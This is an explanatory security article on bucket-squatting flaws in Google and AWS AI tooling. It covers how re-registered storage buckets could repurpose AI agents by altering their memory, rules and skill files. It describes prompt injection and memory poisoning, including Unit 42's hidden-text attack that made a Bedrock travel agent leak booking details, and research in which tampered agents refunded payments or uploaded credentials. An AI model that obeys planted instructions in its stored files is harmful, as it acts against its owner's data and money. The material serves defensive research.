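The test model was in a format based on pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. Whoever writes the file can therefore choose code that runs when another program loads it. Checking afterwards that the file contained a real model doesn't help, because the code has already run. This is how pickle normally works, and Python's documentation, which Amiad quotes, warns never to load a pickle file that someone could have tampered with. Developers commonly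 save Python models this way anyway.

In Unit 42's test, the replacement's code ran when the researchers deployed the model. It collected the server's environment variables and an access token and sent them to an address the researchers controlled. The token belonged to a service account in a project that Google runs to host customers' models. The researchers could use it to read models from other deployments in that project, including a complete one with its trained weights, and some of Google's logs for the project.

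The token could also be used in the customer's own project to list the datasets and tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and to see who had access to each dataset. Hadad doesn't report reading the tables' contents. The researchers found the other models in their own test environment, so the test doesn't show that a token from one customer's model could open another customer's models.

A file format that can only hold numbers would have stopped the code from running, but the stranger could still have substituted a model that gave wrong answers. Checking the file's digest would have prevented both. The SDK had the genuine file and could have sent Google its digest along with the upload, as AWS's CDK could have done with its templates. Google's fixes dealt with the bucket's name and owner instead.

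### Two fixes and no CVE number

Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it the highest severity rating within five days. Version 1.144.0 of the SDK, released on 31 March, added random characters to the default bucket name. Version 1.148.0 followed on 15 April with an ownership check that works even if a stranger learns the bucket's name.

In September 2025, Amir and Mulugeta of Google Cloud's security office published advice on combating bucket squatting. Five months later, Google released version 1.139.0 of its SDK, which still had the flaw.

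Google Cloud's *Changelog* lists new safeguards and warnings about loading pickle-based models in version 1.140.0, released the day before Unit 42 sent its report. Unit 42 tested that version and found it vulnerable. The safeguards may have applied only when a developer loaded a model through the SDK, but in this attack Google's server loaded it.

Unit 42 tested only versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, which Hadad lists as the affected versions. The changelog shows no relevant fix in the next three releases, so they were probably vulnerable too, and older versions may have been as well. Anyone using a version before 1.148.0 should upgrade.

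Some users may never hear about the problem. Publicly known software flaws normally get a number in a catalogue called CVE, and many companies look for outdated software by comparing what they have installed with that catalogue. The upload flaw had no CVE number when The Hacker News reported on it, and Google Cloud doesn't mention it in its platform security bulletins. The faulty code was in a library that customers install themselves, and The Hacker News advises them to check every place it runs, including notebooks and training pipelines. An old copy in a forgotten pipeline will keep using the predictable name, just as old copies of Fernhill's installer keep using the company's former address.

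### The earlier flaw in Vertex AI Experiments

The upload flaw is easily confused with CVE-2026-2473, which Amiad found in Vertex AI Experiments, a different part of the same SDK. Experiments lets developers save and compare the results of several attempts at a model. It used the same default bucket name and also did not check who owned the bucket.

An uploaded model runs on Google's server, but an engineer opens a saved experiment in a notebook or on their own computer, so malicious code in the experiment could take over that computer and the engineer's account. The attacker presumably also had much longer than 2.5 seconds to replace the experiment, since it may sit in the bucket for days before anyone opens it.

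OSV's *GHSA-wh2j-26j7-9728* (2026) lists more than 110 affected releases. Google fixed the flaw on 8 January 2026 by requiring developers to specify a storage location when they save a model to an experiment. The fix removed the default bucket from this feature, but model uploads still used one, which Unit 42 reported two months later.

In its February bulletin, Google told customers they didn't need to do anything about CVE-2026-2473. That is puzzling, because an old copy of the SDK on a customer's computer would still use the old bucket name. Google did tell customers to update for another flaw in the same library, announced the same day. Google may also have blocked the Experiments attack on its own servers, but the bulletin doesn't mention this, so updating is the safer choice.

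### Company data on its way to Gemini Enterprise

Amiad found a third Google flaw in Gemini Enterprise, formerly called Agentspace, which gives AI agents access to a company's data. When a customer imported data from certain sources, such as databases, the service temporarily stored it in a bucket whose name consisted of the customer's project number, the location and the type of source. An attacker needed only the project number, which Amiad describes as simple to find.

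Whoever held the bucket could read the data and change it on the way. Amiad lists leaks, manipulated answers and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI model will read) among the possible results. This doesn't require a pickle file, because ordinary text can be enough to influence an agent.

NVD's *CVE-2026-1727 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that the service also used predictable bucket names for error logs. It lists Google's severity score as 9.1 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for the Experiments flaw. Because Google runs the service, it could protect every customer at once, and had done so by 12 December 2025, about two months before the disclosure.

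### Code added while building an agent

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs AI agents for AWS customers. Its Starter Toolkit takes an agent written on a developer's computer and deploys it to the service, according to *Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit*, the project's page on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages.

AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (16 March 2026) explains that the toolkit didn't verify who owned an S3 bucket. A stranger could have inserted code during the build, and that code would then have run in AgentCore. It could have become part of the agent itself, whereas with Vertex AI the stranger's code ran on the server that hosted a model.

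AWS doesn't name the bucket or the files in it. NVD's *CVE-2026-4269 Detail* (2026) classifies the flaw as both unverified ownership and predictable identifiers, so an attacker would probably exploit it by registering a guessable bucket name. The flaw lets a stranger run code inside a customer's agent, but AWS rated it only 5.8, or medium, because AWS considered the attack difficult and counted the toolkit itself as unharmed. It rated the possible damage to other systems as high.

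The flaw affected only people who used a version of the toolkit before 0.1.13 and built after 24 September 2025. AWS doesn't explain the date. Perhaps people who had built earlier already owned the buckets they needed, so nobody else could take the names. AWS now recommends a newer command-line tool, according to PyPI's *A starter toolkit for using Bedrock AgentCore*, but that doesn't update the copies developers already have.

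### Source code sent for a security review

AWS Security Agent uses AI to review code for weaknesses and to test systems by attacking them. The flaws were in a plugin and in a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A code scan stores an archive of the customer's source code in a bucket whose name is `security-agent-scans` followed by the account number and region.

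AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026), published on 10 September, covers the plugin and the MCP server respectively. Neither tool checked who owned the bucket. When a customer asked for a security review, someone who had registered the bucket's name first could have received the customer's private source code, along with any credentials and infrastructure state in the archive. Infrastructure state is a record of the cloud systems a company has set up, and it can contain passwords.

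The AWS bulletin mentions only theft. A stranger who controlled the bucket might also have been able to remove a weakness from the archive before the scan, so that the review missed it.

AWS added the missing checks in version 1.1.0 of the plugin and version 0.2.0 of the server. It warns that upgrading doesn't release a name that someone else has registered, and recommends that customers check who owns their scan bucket. Customers who haven't used the tool yet can create the bucket in advance. Developers who copied the code into their own tools have to fix those copies too.

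### Which flaws could return after a deletion

A stranger can exploit these flaws only if the bucket's name is free and the customer's software will use it later. Hadad's main example is a project that has never used Vertex AI in a particular region. Deleting the bucket creates the same conditions.

Suppose a company deletes its default staging bucket in May and uploads another model in July, using a vulnerable version of the SDK. If a stranger has registered the bucket's name in the meantime, the SDK will upload the model to the stranger's bucket. Otherwise, the SDK will create a new bucket with that name for the company, so nobody else can register it. This makes the SDK a little safer than CDK, which didn't replace a deleted staging bucket when a customer deployed something.

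The same reasoning applies to Gemini Enterprise's imports and AWS Security Agent's scans, because each used the same bucket name every time. AWS advises creating the scan bucket in advance, but for the same reason, this protects a customer with an old version only while they keep the bucket. AWS's bulletin on AgentCore is too brief to show whether the reasoning applies there too. If earlier users were safe because they already had their buckets, deleting those buckets would have exposed them.

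Vertex AI Experiments may be the closest match to Fernhill's situation, because the record of an experiment can outlast the bucket that held its files. A stranger could re-register the bucket's name and put a malicious pickle file at the old file's path. An engineer who reopened the experiment a year later would then run the stranger's code. The stranger would need to know the full path, which is harder to guess than the bucket's name. Google describes its fix as a requirement for saving models, so it is unclear whether newer versions of the SDK would refuse to load a file from an old address.

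### Finding flaws with a language model

Unit 42 used a large language model to help find the upload flaw. The researchers repeatedly narrowed the model's focus and told it which patterns to look for. This led them to code in the SDK that used details of a customer's project to create cloud resources, such as buckets. Hadad writes that analysis is now much faster than when it took days, but doesn't identify the model or report the cost, the hours saved or the number of false leads.

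The flaw is well suited to this kind of search because the faulty part of the SDK is only about six lines long, the code is public, and the pattern is easy to describe. The program builds a predictable bucket name and tests whether the bucket exists, but never checks who owns it. Anyone, including the maintainers of other cloud tools, could look for the same pattern in those tools at little cost. One success doesn't show how many such flaws remain, but it suggests that the expense of an expert's time no longer does much to keep them from being found.

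An attacker would still need to find customers to target, which may not be hard. Amiad found a similar flaw in Cloud Run, a general Google service for running programs. There, the customer's public web address contained every variable part of the bucket's name.

Language models could help with abandoned buckets in a different way. An ordinary text search can find bucket addresses in old packages, but it takes more work to read each program and find out whether it checks the downloaded file and whether it runs it. watchTowr did this for some of its most interesting requests, and a language model could do it for thousands of packages. Unit 42 didn't attempt that, so its work doesn't show how many such packages a search would find.

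### Whether anyone exploited the flaws

No publicly known attacks have used any of the three Google AI flaws. The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no exploitation of the upload flaw, and Amiad writes that Google patched the flaws he reported before anyone could exploit them. In GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, the US agency CISA lists exploitation of the Experiments flaw as "none". Arawa's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026) shows the same rating for Gemini Enterprise. Both ratings date from three days after disclosure, so they can't rule out later attacks on people who hadn't updated.

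AWS's two bulletins don't say whether anyone exploited the flaws in its tools.

As with bignum, victims might not have noticed an attack, since the upload and the deployment both succeeded in Unit 42's test. Google and Amazon can look for attacks much more easily because they know who owns each bucket. AWS estimated how many CDK users were susceptible, but none of these disclosures includes a similar figure.

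Customers can do a simpler check themselves by looking for the staging bucket's default name in their own list of buckets. If a bucket with that name exists but isn't on the list, somebody else owns it. The check can't detect a stranger who has already deleted the bucket.

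## Whether an AI agent could be repurposed through its storage

The flaws in Google's and Amazon's tools mostly let a stranger interfere while a customer was uploading, building or importing something. An AI agent can depend on a bucket for much longer, because many agents load their instructions and memories from storage every time they start. If someone else registers the bucket's name, the agent could be repurposed, meaning that it keeps running but follows code, instructions or memories that its operator didn't supply.

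Nobody seems to have publicly documented an AI agent being taken over through a deleted bucket. The argument that it could happen is based on how agents load their files, how AWS treats buckets and accounts, and two experiments in which researchers tampered with an agent's stored files by other means.

### What an agent keeps in storage

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and stored memory. A program sends the model a request along with the instructions and any relevant memories. The model either answers or calls a tool, such as one that sends email. The program runs the tool and gives the model the result, and the loop continues until the task is finished. The model keeps nothing between sessions, so whatever an agent seems to remember about its user comes from saved files.

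OpenClaw, a popular personal agent that normally runs on its owner's computer, saves much of its instructions and memory as plain text. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists `AGENTS.md` for operating instructions, `SOUL.md` for the agent's persona and limits, `USER.md` for facts about the owner, and `MEMORY.md` for long-term memory. The agent also has skills, which combine a written description with scripts it can run. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) identifies `AGENTS.md` as the main file governing an OpenClaw agent's behaviour. Anyone who can edit these files can change what the agent does without changing the model.

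OpenClaw keeps its files on the local disk by default, so re-registering a bucket name can't affect an ordinary installation. Agents that run in the cloud often need to store them elsewhere. *OpenClaw on AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, describes a sample setup from AWS engineers for running OpenClaw on virtual machines that disappear when idle. The setup restores OpenClaw's whole directory from S3 before the agent starts, then saves it back every five minutes and at shutdown.

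Other agent software offers the same option. Strands Agents is AWS's open-source framework for building agents. Strands Agents' *Storage* suggests the local disk for development and S3 for production agents that run as several copies. AWS also lets agents on AgentCore load shared skills and prompt templates from S3-backed storage at the start of each session. Nobody has published a count of agents that use buckets this way, but the practice is clearly ordinary.

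### Four conditions for a takeover

Suppose that Fernhill, the invented printer software company, has an agent that answers customers' questions and keeps its instructions and memory in a bucket. A stranger who re-registered the bucket's name could repurpose the agent only if:

1. the agent outlives the bucket,
2. it refers to the bucket by name alone,
3. it loads files from the bucket again after the name changes hands, and
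4. it accepts what it receives.

An agent built with Strands Agents can easily meet the second and third conditions. The library's *strands.session.s3_session_manager* module reads and writes files using only the bucket's name and the file's key. A developer can set the region and credentials, but not which account should own the bucket. Strands Agents has since added another storage component, whose listed settings don't include the owner either. Each time the agent starts, it restores whatever it finds in the bucket.

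The code does little to enforce the fourth condition beyond requiring valid JSON (a common text format for data) in the expected layout. A digest or signature could stop a substituted script, but an agent's memory changes in every session, so the agent would have to sign each new version itself with a key stored outside the bucket.

That leaves the first condition, which is where most agents are probably safe.

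### When an agent outlives its bucket

Whether an agent can outlive its bucket depends on where it runs and whose credentials it uses:

| Where the agent runs | How it reaches the bucket | If the bucket's account closes | If someone deletes only the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same AWS account | With that account's permissions | The agent stops too | The agent can keep running |
| On a separate server | With keys from the bucket's account | The keys stop working | The agent can keep running |
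| On a separate server or in another account | With another account's keys | The agent can keep running | The agent can keep running |
| On a personal computer | By public download from a vendor or defunct project | The agent can keep running | The agent can keep running |

If Fernhill went out of business and closed the AWS account that held both its agent and its bucket, the agent would stop first. A customer who closes an account can't use AWS services unless they reopen it, which AWS allows for 90 days. University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Closing an Account* explains that services running before the closure resume if the customer reopens the account, which implies that they stop when it closes. Some services are exceptions, such as CloudTrail, which records activity in an AWS account and can go on delivering records after closure, but an agent running on an ordinary cloud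 machine would stop.

After the 90 days, AWS closes the account permanently and deletes its contents. AWS's guide to closing an account doesn't cover what happens to its bucket names. The best evidence is a thread on AWS's forum, *Cannot re-create S3 bucket present in a deleted account*. A user had closed an account without deleting its bucket, and about a month later couldn't create a bucket with the same name. According to the accepted answer, nobody can take the name during the 90 days, because the owner might still reopen the account and need it.

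The answer advised waiting for the 90 days to pass, which implies that the name then becomes available to anyone. A second answer claimed AWS may hold such names for much longer, but other users voted it down and disputed parts of it. If the accepted answer is right, a bucket's name is protected for about three months after the account is closed, compared with hours or days at most after the bucket is deleted. AWS never reuses the closed account's number.

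A separate server that used keys from the closed account wouldn't be at risk either. S3 rejects requests signed with keys that are no longer valid, even for public files, so the agent couldn't read the stranger's files.

Within a single account, the risk comes from deleting a bucket that an agent still uses. An engineer trying to cut costs might see an old bucket full of small text files and not know that an agent loads them. This kind of mistake has happened with CDK, where about a tenth of the users Aqua Security identified were missing a staging bucket that CDK still expected.

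A personal agent that loads files from someone else's bucket is the most exposed. For example, a start-up might publish a skill that downloads its latest prompts from a public bucket, and then fail. The agent would keep running, because its owner has their own computer and pays for their own access to a model. The owner may never have known that the bucket existed. This is very close to what happened to Fernhill's installer, except that an installer normally runs once, while an agent may fetch the file every day. If the skill downloads its files only once, when the owner installs it, the third condition is not met and existing users are safe.

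An agent with no operator is a less likely victim than it sounds, because it needs a working machine and usually a paid account with a model provider. It will tend to stop when the credit card on that account expires. An agent that runs an open model on its own hardware could last longer.

### Why signed requests may not help

An agent that uses a private bucket signs its requests with a secret key. If a stranger re-registers the bucket's name, these requests can still succeed, because the stranger decides whom the bucket admits. As with uploaded backups, the signature identifies the sender but does not verify who owns the bucket.

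When an agent in one account uses a bucket in another, both sides normally have to allow it. On the agent's side, a policy lists the buckets its role may use. S3 policies identify a bucket by its Amazon Resource Name (ARN), and AWS states that the ARN of an S3 bucket leaves out the account number and region. The ARN of Fernhill's agent bucket might be:

`arn:aws:s3:::amzn-s3-demo-fernhill-agent`

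The region and account number would go in the empty spaces between the last three colons. After a stranger re-registers the name, the same ARN refers to the stranger's bucket, and the agent's role has permission to use it without anyone at Fernhill changing anything.

A stranger who re-registers a deleted bucket's name writes the new bucket's policy. According to AWS's *How Amazon S3 works with IAM*, that policy can grant access to one particular account or to everyone. AWS strongly advises customers never to let anonymous users write to a bucket, but a stranger who wants the agent's uploads has no reason to follow that advice.

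S3's permissions don't always work this way. An access point, which is a separate entrance to a bucket with its own rules, has an ARN that includes the region and account number.

Narrower permissions don't necessarily solve the problem. In the OpenClaw sample, each container gets temporary credentials that limit it to one user's files, which stops users from reading each other's memories. If the rule behind those credentials identifies the bucket by an ordinary ARN, it would apply equally to a bucket that a stranger re-registered under the same name.

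### How agents behaved after researchers altered their files

The fourth condition depends partly on the model, which might refuse to follow a suspicious instruction. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a live OpenClaw agent running on a Mac Mini with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. The researchers owned all the accounts, and Stripe was in test mode, so no real money moved.

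The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger, refunding every recent payment or deleting the agent's own workspace. They ran each of four models through 88 test cases, 12 with no tampering and 76 with altered memory, instructions or skills, and repeated each case five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without first asking for confirmation.

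With no tampering, the agent took the harmful action in 24.6% of attempts on average. Tampering with its memory raised the average to 74.4%, with its skills to 68.3%, and with the files that describe its identity, owner and rules to 64.3%.

In the main tests, the researchers altered the memory and identity files by sending the agent messages that persuaded it to edit them. The agent sometimes refused. Someone who controlled the bucket wouldn't need the agent's cooperation, so a different part of the study is more relevant here. Wang and colleagues also put altered memory and identity files in place before the session began. The table gives those results, along with the results for skills, which the researchers simply installed:

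| What the researchers altered | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| A script in a skill | 100% | 98.6% | 77.1% | 100% |
| Long-term memory | 98.3% | 100% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Identity, owner and rules files | 93.1% | 91.5% | 76.2% | 60.8% |
| The written description of a skill | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 3.3% |

These figures probably overstate what a stranger who re-registered a bucket name could achieve, because the researchers wrote both the altered file and the user's next request. In one test, the false memory recorded a habit of making batch refunds, and the user then asked for "the usual refund pass". A real owner without that habit would not make that request, so the stranger would have to build the attack around something the owner already does.

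The scoring may understate how often the attack would succeed, because the researchers counted it as a failure if the agent asked for confirmation, and a busy owner might have clicked "yes". None of the models is newer than early 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

### Code

Code gives a new bucket owner the most control, and the model is least likely to block it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a skill looked up the computer's internet address. Its description was harmless and it gave the right answer, but its script also deleted the agent's workspace in the background. Most of the models ran such scripts without reading them. GPT-5.4 sometimes read them and refused, which explains its lower figure.

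Using a careful model helps little here. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful instruction in 3.3% of attempts when it was in a skill's written description, but in 100% of attempts when the harm was in a script.

A substituted script takes effect when the agent next downloads and runs it, and it runs with the agent's permissions. OpenClaw normally has full access to its owner's computer, so the script would too. The AWS sample is safer because it runs OpenClaw under a restricted user account and limits its outbound connections to HTTPS. That limits the damage to other systems, though a script can still send data out over HTTPS.

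### Configuration and instructions

Configuration settings take effect without the model's involvement, so the model cannot refuse them. OpenClaw's settings include which model the agent uses and a list of people who may contact it through WhatsApp. A stranger who could edit that list could add their own number and start giving the agent orders, and would look to the model like any other authorised user.

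OpenClaw passes written instructions to the model by adding its instruction files to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, on the first turn of a new session. *Agents of Chaos* describes an OpenClaw version that added at least one of the files on every turn. The difference hardly matters in the AWS sample, which downloads the files only when a session starts, so a change in the bucket can't take effect until the next session. On temporary machines that may be within hours, but an agent that runs continuously on a server might not reload its files for months.

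Strands Agents can store an agent's system prompt in the bucket. It recommends saving a single-agent session as a snapshot, which contains the system prompt, the conversation and the agent's other saved data. The agent restores the latest snapshot when it starts, so a stranger who edited that file could probably replace the agent's basic instructions as well as its memories.

Models resisted altered identity and rules files somewhat better than altered memory, but the lowest attack success rate was still 60.8%. In one example, the researchers added a web address to `USER.md` as the owner's backup location. When the user asked the agent to copy its settings there, it uploaded the login credentials. Wang and colleagues note that the agent still recognised the credentials as sensitive, but the file made the destination look approved. They consider such changes hard to detect because there is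 no outside record of the owner's preferences.

### Memory

A false memory can make a harmful action look routine. Opus 4.6 carried out 80% of the attacks when the false information was in its long-term memory file, but only 40% when it came up earlier in the same conversation. It apparently gave more weight to claims because they were in storage, which would help an attacker who controls that storage.

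Strands also restores the conversation. A stranger could add a message in which the user seems to have approved a payment. The agent would load it as part of its history, and it would look the same to the model as a real message. Nobody has published a test of this, and a model might still ask the user before paying.

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an October 2025 test of memory on Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. The researchers built a travel assistant that ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model and could book trips and read web pages. Bedrock used a model to summarize each conversation when it ended, then added the summary to the agent's system instructions in later conversations. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

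The attack began when a user asked the assistant to read a travel guide that contained hidden text. The assistant answered normally, but the hidden text became part of the conversation that Bedrock summarised, and it caused the model to include the attacker's instructions in the summary. Days later, the user returned to book another trip. The assistant made the booking and showed the user only a normal confirmation, but it also sent the details to the attacker by requesting a web page whose address contained them.

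Unit 42 gives no success rate, so the test shows only that the attack can work. The researchers had also left Bedrock's guardrails off. Amazon replied that turning them on, with the policy against prompt attacks, provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this attack. Those protections might not help if someone edited the memory directly, because the false memory wouldn't have to pass through a web page or a user's message. To catch it, a filter would have to examine memories as the agent loads them.

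Neither Unit 42 nor Wang and colleagues used a bucket to alter the agent. Their experiments are evidence for the fourth condition but don't show how often the first three hold. Taking over a bucket could also affect more people at once. Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory, so the malicious page affected one person, but a company may keep every user's sessions in one bucket, and whoever took over its name could tamper with all of them.

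### Safeguards kept in the same storage

Wang and colleagues tested several defences, mostly on Sonnet 4.5, the model most vulnerable to altered files. The best was a checklist that the agent had to go through before any consequential action. It cut the attack success rate to 17.5% for memory and 9.2% for identity and rules files, but only to 63.8% for skills, because their scripts ran without the model checking them. The agent had to load the checklist at the start of the session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent didn't use it, and success rates stayed above 70%.

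In another test, run on all four models, the researchers told the agent to get its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The share of malicious edits it accepted fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also stopped making most legitimate edits, so it could hardly learn anything new.

The approval rule would not stop a stranger who controlled the bucket, because the stranger would edit the files without going through the agent. All the defences were text files in the agent's workspace, so if the agent downloaded its whole workspace from the bucket, as in the AWS sample, the stranger could delete the checklist and the approval rule. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents need protection outside the model, such as signed code and restricted environments for running scripts.

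### Whether a takeover would be silent

A takeover would usually be preceded by visible errors, because the agent's requests fail after the bucket is deleted and until a stranger claims its name. A Strands agent that can't find its bucket raises an error and doesn't start. If Fernhill's help agent stopped answering customers for several days, somebody would probably investigate and might discover the missing bucket before a stranger did.

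But the gap can be short or easy to miss. An intruder who deletes the bucket can sometimes re-register its name immediately, as Unit 42 did. If the developer made the download optional, as bignum's developers did, the agent carries on with an older copy. Some operators also pay little attention to their agents, so an agent that writes a weekly report nobody reads could fail for months.

Once the stranger has given the agent access to a new bucket, the errors can stop even if the bucket is empty. When the Strands session code doesn't find a saved session, it creates a new one, records this only in a debug log, and starts writing to the bucket. The agent works again, but without any of its saved memory. An agent that was already running when the bucket changed owners is more likely to fail visibly, because the code reports an error when it tries to update a record that no longer exists.

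OpenClaw has a better safeguard against this. It records the workspaces it has encountered, and if one disappears, it will not silently run setup again. But it stores that record in a database inside the same directory that the AWS sample restores from S3. If the database came from the empty bucket too, OpenClaw would have no record of the missing workspace. The documentation describes a check for missing workspaces but none for altered ones.

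The stranger also doesn't at first know what the old bucket contained. An agent that has lost its memory, or whose tone suddenly changes, could make its users suspicious. If the agent only reads from the bucket, the stranger would have to write convincing replacement files. The stranger could learn the file names from the agent's requests, and OpenClaw and Strands both publish their layouts, but the stranger still wouldn't know what a particular user had told the agent.

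An agent that also writes to its bucket could supply the files a stranger needs to repurpose it. If the OpenClaw sample were running when the stranger re-registered the bucket name, and the stranger had given it access to the new bucket, its next save could upload its memory, user profile and settings. The stranger could then return the same files with one sentence added, much as an attacker could have added a role to a template that CDK had just uploaded. The agent would still remember everything. The stranger would have to make the edit after the session's last save, because the agent's regular saves would overwrite any earlier change.

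From then on, whether owners notice the takeover depends mostly on what the stranger wants. They notice refunds and deleted files, but are much less likely to notice an agent that does its job and also copies their data, as Unit 42's travel assistant did. Bedrock can log every prompt and response and trace each use of a tool, so an operator who read those logs would have seen the extra web request, but the booking confirmation gave the user no reason to ask for the logs.

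The model may also reveal the attack. With altered identity and rules files, Opus 4.6 didn't carry out the harmful action in about 39% of attempts, including cases where it refused or asked the user a question. An owner asked about a backup address they never set up might investigate, but an agent running overnight has nobody to ask.

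## How ownership checks and naming rules can close the gap

An agent built with Strands Agents would accept a stranger's files because its requests name a bucket but not the account that should own it. Software can include that account's number in its requests, and a company can impose a similar check on everything that runs in its AWS accounts. Neither measure protects the old copies of Fernhill's installer, which nobody can update. Their safety depends on whether Fernhill keeps the bucket and, if it doesn't, whether AWS lets anyone else register the name.

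### Sending the expected owner's account number

S3 has offered an ownership check since September 2020, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 bucket owner condition helps to validate correct bucket ownership* (2020). To use it, a program adds the expected owner's 12-digit account number to its request. S3 first compares that number with the account number of the bucket's actual owner. If the two differ, the request fails with an "Access Denied" error.

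Suppose Fernhill's agent sends the number, and somebody deletes its bucket. The agent first gets a "no such bucket" error. Once a stranger re-registers the name and opens the new bucket, the agent gets "Access Denied", so it doesn't load the stranger's files or upload its own memory for the stranger to edit. The errors continue until somebody at Fernhill deals with them, whereas without the check they would stop as soon as the stranger opened the bucket.

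The program has to get the account number from somewhere other than the bucket. This is easy when the program and the bucket are in the same account, because the program can look up its own account number through AWS. Sample code in AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* does this to build a bucket name. If the bucket is in another account, the developer has to record the number in the program's settings and change it if the bucket moves.

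AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* recommends the check whenever a program knows who should own the bucket. The check works for all object operations, but copying an object from one bucket to another requires two account numbers, one for each bucket's owner. It verifies only ownership, so if Fernhill had left its own bucket open to public uploads, a stranger could have put a malicious file there and the check would still have passed.

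AWS describes the feature mainly as protection against accidents. In its documentation, a developer forgets to change a setting, and her live application writes customer data to her own test bucket. *Missing Amazon S3 bucket owner condition*, a rule in Amazon's code scanner, gives a similar example and rates a missing owner check "Low". That rating seems reasonable for a mix-up between two accounts of the same company, but too low for a program that runs what it downloads. AWS rated the missing ownership check in its AgentCore toolkit as medium.

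This feature doesn't protect ordinary anonymous downloads. The account number goes in a request header rather than the web address, so Fernhill can't include it in a link. A browser or an old script sends only the address, so S3 has no expected owner to compare with the actual one. AWS's documentation doesn't specify whether S3 would apply the check to an unsigned request that included the header. Even if it does, somebody would have to edit the download script to add the header, and they could add the file's digest instead. The digest would also catch a malicious file in a bucket that still belonged to the right account.

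This is why Benjamin Harris of watchTowr told TechTarget that he didn't consider the ownership check relevant to his team's findings. He is right about most of the requests that watchTowr published, which came from browsers, update tools and scripts that fetched public files. But the check may have been relevant to the requests that came with AWS credentials, since the software that sent them could have sent an account number too.

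### Policies that cover a whole organisation

A developer can't always add the ownership check, for example when a library such as Strands has no setting for it. An administrator can get much the same result by changing the permissions of the role that the agent uses. An S3 bucket's ARN doesn't contain an account number, but a policy can include a separate condition on which account owns the bucket. AWS used such a condition to fix CDK.

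A company with many AWS accounts can apply such a condition to all of them through AWS Organizations, a service for managing accounts as a group. Its service control policies limit what people and programs in those accounts may do, and one such policy can block every S3 request to a bucket outside the organisation. This protects both old and new programs without code changes, as long as they sign their requests with the organisation's credentials.

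A service control policy can't restrict anonymous downloads, because no user or role makes them. It also doesn't apply to the organisation's management account, which administers the others. Other accounts in the same organisation still count as internal, so a dishonest employee could use one to take over a deleted name, much as Unit 42 did on Azure with a second subscription.

Companies also have good reasons to use buckets they don't own. A supplier may deliver data through one, and some AWS services keep files that customers need in buckets that AWS owns. The administrator has to list these as exceptions. An exception for a supplier's account number remains safe if the supplier deletes a bucket, but an exception for the bucket's name would admit whoever re-registers that name.

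AWS also delivers some data itself, without using a role that the customer controls. For instance, its load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across several servers, can save their logs to a bucket. AWS advises customers to stop this delivery before deleting the bucket, because the logs could otherwise go to a new bucket that another user creates with the same name. Google's log sinks now check which project owns the bucket, so a similar mistake there produces an error.

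### Keeping the old bucket

A bucket's owner can prevent re-registration by not deleting the bucket. AWS recommends emptying an unwanted bucket, keeping it and blocking requests to it. Bacchi's *S3 Bucket Takeover Neutralization* gives the same advice for any public bucket that production software has used, and points out that keeping the bucket would have prevented the bignum hijack.

An empty bucket can generate charges because AWS bills for requests, including many that fail, as well as for storage. Bacchi writes that an empty bucket never generates a charge, but this accounts only for storage. Before 2024, anyone who knew a bucket's name could run up its owner's bill, because AWS charged for uploads even when it refused them. Willison gives the price as $5 per million uploads. At that rate, the 100 million uploads that Maciej Pocwierz's bucket received in one day would have cost at least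 $500, though AWS refunded him.

Bucket owners no longer pay for "Access Denied" responses to requests from outside their own account or organisation, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024). AWS announced the change in May 2024, two weeks after Willison's post, and finished it in August. If Fernhill makes its old bucket private, it can refuse millions of requests from customers' computers at no cost.

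The bucket has to be private as well as empty to avoid charges for failed requests. If anyone can list its contents, S3 returns a missing-file error, which AWS's *Billing for Amazon S3 error responses* doesn't list as free. Charges can also apply if the bucket is set up as a website with its own error page. The amounts are small for most buckets.

Keeping the bucket private breaks the same downloads as deleting it. Fernhill's installer gets "Access Denied" instead of "no such bucket", and in both cases it stops or continues without the file. But while the original owner keeps the bucket, a stranger can't register its name and supply their own file to the installer.

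Fernhill could also leave the bucket public for a while and publish one last signed update there that switches its customers' software to a new address. If GitUp's developers had done this, many of the copies that contacted watchTowr's bucket would have switched to the new address years earlier. Fernhill would have to pay for the downloads, and the update wouldn't correct the address in a script that somebody had copied into a manual.

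The greater risk is that a future colleague clearing out the account deletes the bucket because it looks unneeded. Bacchi suggests adding an empty file with a name that warns against deleting the bucket. The file also makes deletion slightly harder, because S3 refuses to delete a bucket that contains anything, but the AWS console offers to empty the bucket first. A policy that forbids deletion gives stronger protection. AWS adds one by default to buckets created by Elastic Beanstalk, its service for running web applications. An organisation can also forbid deletion across many accounts.

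### When the owner's account closes

Keeping an empty bucket reserves its name only while the account stays open. If Fernhill goes bankrupt and closes its account, AWS deletes the account's contents after 90 days, and the bucket's name probably becomes available for others to register. Customers' computers may keep running the installer for years. This is the worst case for public downloads, and it can happen even to an owner who followed AWS's advice.

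A company that buys Fernhill's products could keep control of the bucket name by taking over the whole AWS account. Moving only the bucket is riskier, because the seller would have to delete it and the buyer would have to re-create it before anyone else claimed the name. If someone else claimed it first, they would control the address from which the product's customers download updates.

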